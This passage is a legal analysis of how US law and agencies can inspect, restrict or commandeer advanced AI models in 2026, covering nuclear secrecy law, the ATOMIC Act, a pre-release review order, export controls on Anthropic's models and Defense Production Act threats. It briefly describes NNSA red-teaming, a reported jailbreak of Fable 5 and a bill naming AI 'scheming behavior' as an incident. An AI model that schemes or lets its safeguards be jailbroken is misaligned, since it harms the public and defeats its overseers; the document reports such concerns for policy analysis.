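The born-secret rule does not cover the better way to train AI models that makes Ashcombe's system valuable, because that method is not data about weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy. Under its rules, the department presumes that mathematics, engineering and other basic science are unclassified.

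Zhang and Henderson raise the harder possibility that an AI system could do scientific research by itself and so reconstruct nuclear secrets. Ashcombe's system might be able to do this if asked. But the act covers data, not the ability to produce them. Neither a physicist who could design a warhead nor her education counts as restricted data. If Ashcombe's system produced a warhead design, the act would make the design secret but not the training method.

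The government could argue that such a powerful system is itself data "concerning" weapon design. That would stretch an already loose word, and a court would have good reason to reject the argument. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) presents the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, but says the authority to do so must come from Congress.

The act also does not cover other dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent or a virus. Zhang and Henderson think the act may override state rules on nuclear information, including part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. By their reasoning, the act would not conflict with the state's rules on chemical and biological weapons.

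Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information will work if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest governments might do better to intervene later in the process. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a bomb-maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Official nuclear tests and the ATOMIC Act

The government already tests models for nuclear risks, mostly by agreement with their developers. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, leads this work for the whole government, according to the department's *AI* page. In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning experts tried to make the model misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this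 was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The setting matters because only people who know the secrets can judge whether an answer reveals one.

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began developing safeguards together, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. One result was a tool to detect when an AI model is giving out nuclear weapons knowledge that someone could misuse, according to *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025). In May 2026 the government's standards institute, NIST, announced wider testing agreements with developers, which allow tests in classified environments. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026).

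The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says that the NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund is providing $28.4 million, but the NNSA must divide it among three projects, including one that monitors wildfires.

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on July 27, 2026. It would establish a testing programme at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Large developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The department would report to Congress within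 a year and then annually during the programme's seven-year life. The bill would protect the developers' trade secrets.

Deseret News (2026) lists five events that the bill would define as an "AI nuclear incident":

- An AI system generates information or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- It generates restricted data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
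- A foreign terrorist organisation or adversary gains unauthorised access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it.
- The system engages in "scheming behavior" related to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The second event would be broader than the existing crime, because it would include restricted data that the system never passed to anyone. But the bill is meant for testing and planning rather than punishment. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that it was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that lawmakers would discuss those later. The bill mainly advances the claim to be told, one of the five claims a government can make.

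Ashcombe might be too small for the bill to cover. Jacobs's office says the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that heavy use of computing power would also qualify a developer, and puts the bill's threshold for an advanced system at 10^26 operations. The newspaper writes "per second", but such thresholds normally count all the operations in a training run. A company whose training method needs unusually little money and computing power could fall below both thresholds.

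Caprio argued that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller ones, since many train their models on the larger companies' systems. This may be true of imitators, but such testing would not help officials find a small company that had made its own discovery.

The bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee on July 29, as the House began its August recess, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

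### Secrecy by contract

A company can also accept secrecy duties by doing classified work. When a contract involves restricted data, the agency must write the Energy Department's rules into it. The company's staff need training before they see restricted data, and trained classifiers must review documents that may contain it.

These duties usually apply to only part of a company. In August 2025, Los Alamos was running OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). OpenAI also sold models from that series commercially. Using a copy for secret work does not make the commercial copies secret. But if the laboratory trained its copy further on weapons data, the new weights might contain that data, and OpenAI could not sell those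 weights.

The NNSA has also shown interest in systems somewhat like Ashcombe's. It invited companies to explain by January 2026 how they might help it build "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", according to its *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission*. If Ashcombe adapted its system under such a contract, the government could classify the adapted version as something produced for it. The original would remain private, but the line between private and classified work would be less clear if engineers used an improvement from the classified project in the company's other models.

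Contracts also spread secrets more widely. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that sensitive data will move through a larger network of organisations with uneven security.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* also applies a stricter criminal rule to contractors of any federal agency and their employees, who may not disclose restricted data whatever their purpose. Read literally, the rule would cover Ashcombe even if its only contract was to supply a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture, though it still would not cover the training method.

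A U.S. Senate bill introduced in June 2026 also bases its coverage of companies on contracts. It defines a covered contractor as a company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Defense Department under an agreement, such as one for training, evaluating or hosting a model.

### Finding out that the system exists

Both secrecy laws depend on the holder coming forward or officials finding out some other way. Davida's university applied for a patent on his cipher device, KMS approached the Atomic Energy Commission about laser fusion, and *The Progressive* delivered its article to the Energy Department, but Ashcombe has made no comparable approach to the government.

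The Atomic Energy Act's duty to report nuclear inventions would probably not help officials here. An automated researcher might help to design a better centrifuge, but so might an ordinary computer, and Congress probably did not mean the duty to cover every general-purpose tool. Unlike a company enriching uranium, Ashcombe would not need a licence for a controlled material, because it could build the system with the chips and electricity it already buys for its other work. Officials might still hear about the system from an employee or an intelligence agency, or guess from the company's sudden progress.

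In June 2026, U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require certain developers to report safety incidents involving their models to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). These reports would tell officials about some dangerous systems, but if Ashcombe's system worked exactly as intended, the company might have no incident to report.

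## The powers used in 2026 to inspect and halt AI models

In June 2026 the US government set out to inspect powerful AI models before their release, and forced one company to switch two models off, without using either of the secrecy laws. On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models.

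### What the executive order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about computer security. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks, and to choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

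Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It can also help officials choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. The order calls for rules to keep whatever developers share confidential and to protect the intellectual property in it.

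This is the claim to be told, one of the five claims a government can make, and under the order developers can choose whether to agree to it. Ashcombe, the hypothetical company with an automated AI researcher, could choose not to disclose its system. Even if it did, the NSA might find that the system fell below the threshold, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities rather than skill at AI research.

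Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the Commerce Department's testing office had already completed more than 40 assessments under its agreements with developers by May 2026. The order added the secret threshold and let the NSA, rather than this civilian office, decide which models are covered. Tillipman thinks this was a mistake, and also cites a report that officials told the office to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

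The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers refuse to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. It also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target.

### Voluntary review or licensing in fact

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause came out of a dispute within Trump's coalition. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, reportedly objected. They feared, among other things, that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump signed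 the order 12 days later, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30.

Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) accept in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the framework is voluntary, but warn that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. *What Should Be Done*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says it is already a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

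Their best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

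As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it received the request while Anthropic's models were under export controls, which the Center for American Progress argues every developer would have seen as a threat. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with officials who were still designing the framework. Its decision doesn't reveal which motive mattered more, but the government was able to delay a major release without giving a formal order.

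The order's promise not to create licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already had. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law without breaching the order, so the promise gives developers little protection. The Center for American Progress also calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the promise, which goes too far as a matter of law.

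Tillipman expects federal purchasing to push companies to take part in the review. An agency buying AI services could give participants a higher score, and later make participation a condition of the contract. Federal security checks on cloud computing developed in this way, from official guidance into a practical requirement and then into law. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order also directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

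The Atomic Energy Commission used similar leverage when it attached conditions to its nuclear permits. A company that wanted to enrich uranium in 1961 could hardly avoid the commission, whereas an AI company can sell to private customers. A developer with no federal business and no foreign users or staff could probably ignore the order, but few of the leading developers are in that position.

### The unpublished framework

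The White House said that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but according to Constantin the framework itself was not.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It wanted the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little.

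Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records that officials had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement reached in September. The office did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

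- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, under an exemption for classified information. This is hard to square with Constantin's report in August that it was not classified.
- Another 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release.
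- The only record that the government linked to the programme's legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

The 28 messages support the critics because they suggest officials were approving early users more than a month before finishing the framework. But the government says it drew the partners' names from customer lists it had received in confidence, so the companies may have proposed many of those names.

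Allen writes that the government created the framework without "legal authority of any kind". A programme that companies can freely decline needs very little authority. Allen's objection becomes serious if officials punish a company for declining, and outsiders cannot check whether they do while the terms are secret. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

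The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can use subpoenas to obtain information from companies without their consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Officials need a possible violation to investigate before they can issue a subpoena, so the FTC would have little reason to subpoena Ashcombe, which has no customers it could deceive about its system.

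### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. The company had kept Mythos from wide release because of its hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

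Within three days another company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an unnamed White House official who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

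Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company had received only spoken evidence. Relations were already poor because of a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models, so outsiders had reason to wonder about motives as well as facts.

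Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent his is-informed letter on the afternoon of June 12. With such a letter, the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

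Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

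The licence requirement applied to sending either model abroad and to releasing it to a foreign national in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country (a "deemed export"). The rule exempts permanent residents, but it covered Anthropic's employees on temporary visas. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it.

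Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. A company that verified its customers' nationality might have cut off only the foreign ones. The worldwide shutdown therefore depended on how Anthropic ran its service as well as on the government's legal power.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government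 thus used a temporary restriction to obtain cooperation that was voluntary under the executive order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on June 30, referring to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Rasser criticizes the government for having no standard way to judge a model's risks and no remedy milder than a shutdown.

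In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control office (the Bureau of Industry and Security), told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision. He said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal question is what Anthropic gives a foreign customer. The customer types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model, and an answer comes back over the internet, but the model never leaves those computers. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control, and the government's authority differs for each.

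| What the government controls | Basis for calling it an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who has them can run the model, so they are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so the rule would reach foreign staff but not ordinary customers |
| Particular answers | An answer could contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Lutnick's letter named the models, not any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help to make |
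| Use of the model through the internet | A user might learn enough from the answers to copy the model | The department had long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export |

Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said a release must reveal the technology, so potential access alone is not enough. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question sees neither its weights nor its code. Mayer Brown adds that companies had read three advisory opinions from the bureau, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, as confirming that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

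In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the bureau control remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the bureau lacked that power in June. The bill is limited evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and only one chamber had acted.

The government's best argument concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, though its maker never sees the original weights. If enough answers can pass on the technology, the government can argue that providing answers releases it. Anthropic would find this danger awkward to dismiss, since it had warned that DeepSeek and other foreign companies were copying its models this way.

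Harvard Law Review offers two replies. First, the possibility of distillation is only potential access, which the 2016 rule excludes. Second, giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk does not count as a release, the risk of distillation probably should not either.

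The comparison with object code is less useful for customers abroad, because the exception covers only releases inside the United States. But those customers don't receive Anthropic's program in any form. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, which weakens the government's case. The risk of distillation could justify limiting how many questions a customer may ask, or checking heavy users more closely, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking about a contract.

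The lawyer's nationality also poses a problem for Lutnick's use of the military intelligence provision, which is tied to particular countries, because he applied it to foreigners from everywhere. The models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about Chinese and Russian spies, as Mayer Brown accepts. He might have argued that Anthropic could not tell a Canadian from a Russian, but his letter did not explain why he included all foreigners.

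Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's best defence, that customers never receive the software, because Anthropic would then not have distributed it widely.

It is not clear that other laws would have served the government better. The president's emergency economic powers can cover services, and the Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Courts have also recognised source code as speech, though Anthropic's customers do not receive source code.

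Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. That seems right for the weights and for foreign employees who work with them directly. To extend that authority to ordinary customers, the government would have had to persuade a court to reject the bureau's own long-standing view.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Anthropic's Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute.

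The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was really about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on that question. Several inventors under secrecy orders had lost their chance of a ruling in the same way.

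Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but chose to negotiate. It was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon dispute, and a lawsuit over the letter could have kept its models offline longer. In its statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress had set out in law and that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

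### How the letter compares with a secrecy order

Like a secrecy order, an is-informed letter is a private notice that binds its recipient before any judge has considered it. Most of the differences between the two favour the government.

| | Secrecy order | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patent application | Officials' view of the risk; no filing needed |
| Decision-maker | The head of an agency, whose request the Commissioner of Patents must follow | The Secretary of Commerce |
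| What it restricts | Disclosure of the invention | Export of the models, or their release to foreign nationals |
| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | Until the department changed or withdrew it |
| Payment for losses | The inventor can claim compensation | None under the provisions that Lutnick cited |

The most important difference is that a company cannot avoid an is-informed letter by choosing not to seek a patent. The government also acted much faster against Anthropic, which lost the use of its product three days after launching it. James Constant, the radar engineer, received his secrecy order eight months after he applied for a patent.

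The letter was less effective than a secrecy order at keeping information secret. Anthropic announced it the same evening and publicly criticised it, and reporters obtained copies within days. Anthropic could still discuss its models with Americans, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order cannot describe the invention even to an American investor. The letter mainly supported the government's claim that it could halt models, and it restricted what the company could say only where technical information would pass to a foreigner.

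Neither the letter nor the executive order gave the government ownership of a model. Lutnick did not demand a copy of the weights or require Anthropic to work for the government. During the 18 days when the public could not use Fable 5, Anthropic still owned it, kept it on its own servers and could let its American engineers improve it.

If officials learned about Ashcombe's automated researcher, they could send a similar letter, and they would have a stronger legal case than they had against Anthropic. Ashcombe has no outside customers, but its foreign engineers presumably work directly with the system's weights and code, and showing these to them probably does count as a release. The company would have to apply for licences for those engineers or take them off the project, but its American engineers could keep the system running.

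## Whether the government could take over a company's AI capability

An export order can stop foreigners from using a model, but it does not let officials use it. For that, the government would have to make the company work for it, which is a claim to use, or take the model over, which is a claim to own. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defence contracts, is the law that comes closest to a claim to use. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic.

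### Priorities and allocations

The act's priority power lets the government issue "rated" orders, which a company must fill before its ordinary orders. The GAO counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Conference Board, a business research group, says the Defense Department has used the power for the B-2 bomber and Air Force One.

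The allocation power is much broader, letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks the government might be able to combine this power with its power to make companies accept contracts, and so force a company to take on new work. But he cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

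The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The act itself requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material, so an order to a single AI company might not need them.

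Another part of the act lets officials collect information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that President Trump later revoked. A new order of this kind could cover Ashcombe, the hypothetical company whose automated AI researcher is unknown to outsiders, if the reporting threshold were low enough. The government would then have a stronger claim to be told about the system than anything in the secrecy laws gives it.

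### Compelling a product the company does not sell

Ashcombe does not sell access to its automated researcher, and it is unclear whether the president could order it to start. Baker notes that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the government can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. He thinks the law would have to say so clearly, and it does not. A Commerce Department regulation lets a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous statutes.

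Rozenshtein separates two demands that the government might make of a company like Anthropic.

The government could ask for the existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use. Officials would say that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic would say that its restrictions were part of the service, and that it offered nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad and mentions "conditions". The regulations also give the company some support, since it can normally reject a buyer who won't meet its established terms of sale.

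The government could instead order the company to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, but a court might not accept that this covers changing a product against its maker's wishes. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused to order it because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the ruling is only a limited guide here.

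Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If a developer's choices about its model's output are editorial, an order to change them might compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some of website operators' decisions about what to show users, but has not ruled on the training of AI models.

A company that received an order would probably obey under protest and go to court immediately, because wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

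### Whether the act is in force

As of early December 2026, most of the act was set to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it. A stopgap spending law had extended the deadline from September 30. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A few provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the president could not issue new orders under the expired ones.

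A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and limit its priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit might not restrain a determined president, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and those emergencies can last for decades, as Truman's did. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

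### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had originally agreed to these terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

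On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept. The company risked losing its contract if it refused, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Officials also warned they might invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would push its products out of military systems.

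Reports differed on what Hegseth wanted. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes a demand to train a version of Claude that would obey military orders, while a later court opinion describes a demand for a contract term. The opinion is the better source, and the demand it describes was easier to defend under the act.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the military could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too risky to keep. Both can be true of the same product, but a government lawyer would find it difficult to argue them at the same time. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

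Anthropic refused on February 26, and the government never invoked the act. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

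Hegseth had issued designations under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions.

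The law in the Washington case covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The department cited Anthropic's power to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The majority held that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that its motives did not matter. The judges also rejected the claim that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In their view, he excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

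Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. Her reading is more convincing, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. If that counts as manipulation, officials could apply the label to any developer that refuses their terms.

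On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

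The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions but ended up ordering its staff to stop using it. Several other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by late February. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the military as a customer. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

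### Seizure needs a law

Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic work for the government, not to seize the company. A president who tried to seize an AI company on his own authority would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman because Congress had not authorised the seizure and the Constitution did not let the president order it alone.

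The Court mentioned two laws that allowed the president to seize property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, whose procedures the government had considered too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, so a company could argue that Congress deliberately removed the power to requisition property from the act that Hegseth threatened to use.

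The other law, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. If a company refuses certain orders for the armed forces, the president can take possession of its plant and run it, in return for fair compensation. The law covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. Artillery shells fit that description much better than access to a general-purpose AI model does. The government might argue that a copy of the weights is an article, but no court seems to have considered the point. A similar law applies in wartime or when war is imminent.

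*Youngstown* therefore limits the president more than the government as a whole. Congress could pass a law letting officials take over AI companies, and the remaining constitutional argument would mostly be about compensation.

### Why compensation does not prevent a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for the private property it takes, but does not forbid the taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which treated trade secrets as property, a trial judge had blocked the government from using and disclosing Monsanto's pesticide data. The Supreme Court lifted the block, holding that courts should not stop a taking that Congress has authorised for a public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The steel companies, by contrast, got their mills back because no law had authorised the seizure.

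An AI company with a good claim for compensation might therefore still have to hand over its model and wait years for a judgment. By then the model could be obsolete, and competitors might have hired its engineers.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as it must for land. To support prices, a federal programme had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent of it in one year. The government argued that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins, and relied on *Monsanto*, where companies had given up data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The Court rejected this argument, reasoning that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants.

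The government would probably compare a powerful AI model to a pesticide. That comparison could support a rule that developers must show their models to inspectors before selling them. It gives much weaker support for making a developer hand over a copy for the government to use, because the government's use has little to do with the product's safety. *Monsanto* fits a copy of the weights better than *Horne* does, because the company would keep its original.

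Under section 1498 of title 28, a patent owner cannot stop the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using an invention. The owner can only sue for reasonable compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, as Alton Hornback had to do over his missile guidance system. A parallel provision covers copyright, which protects computer code. Neither provision requires the owner to explain anything or hand over files, and neither covers trade secrets. Section 1498 would be of little use against Ashcombe, which has no patents and keeps its code on its own servers.

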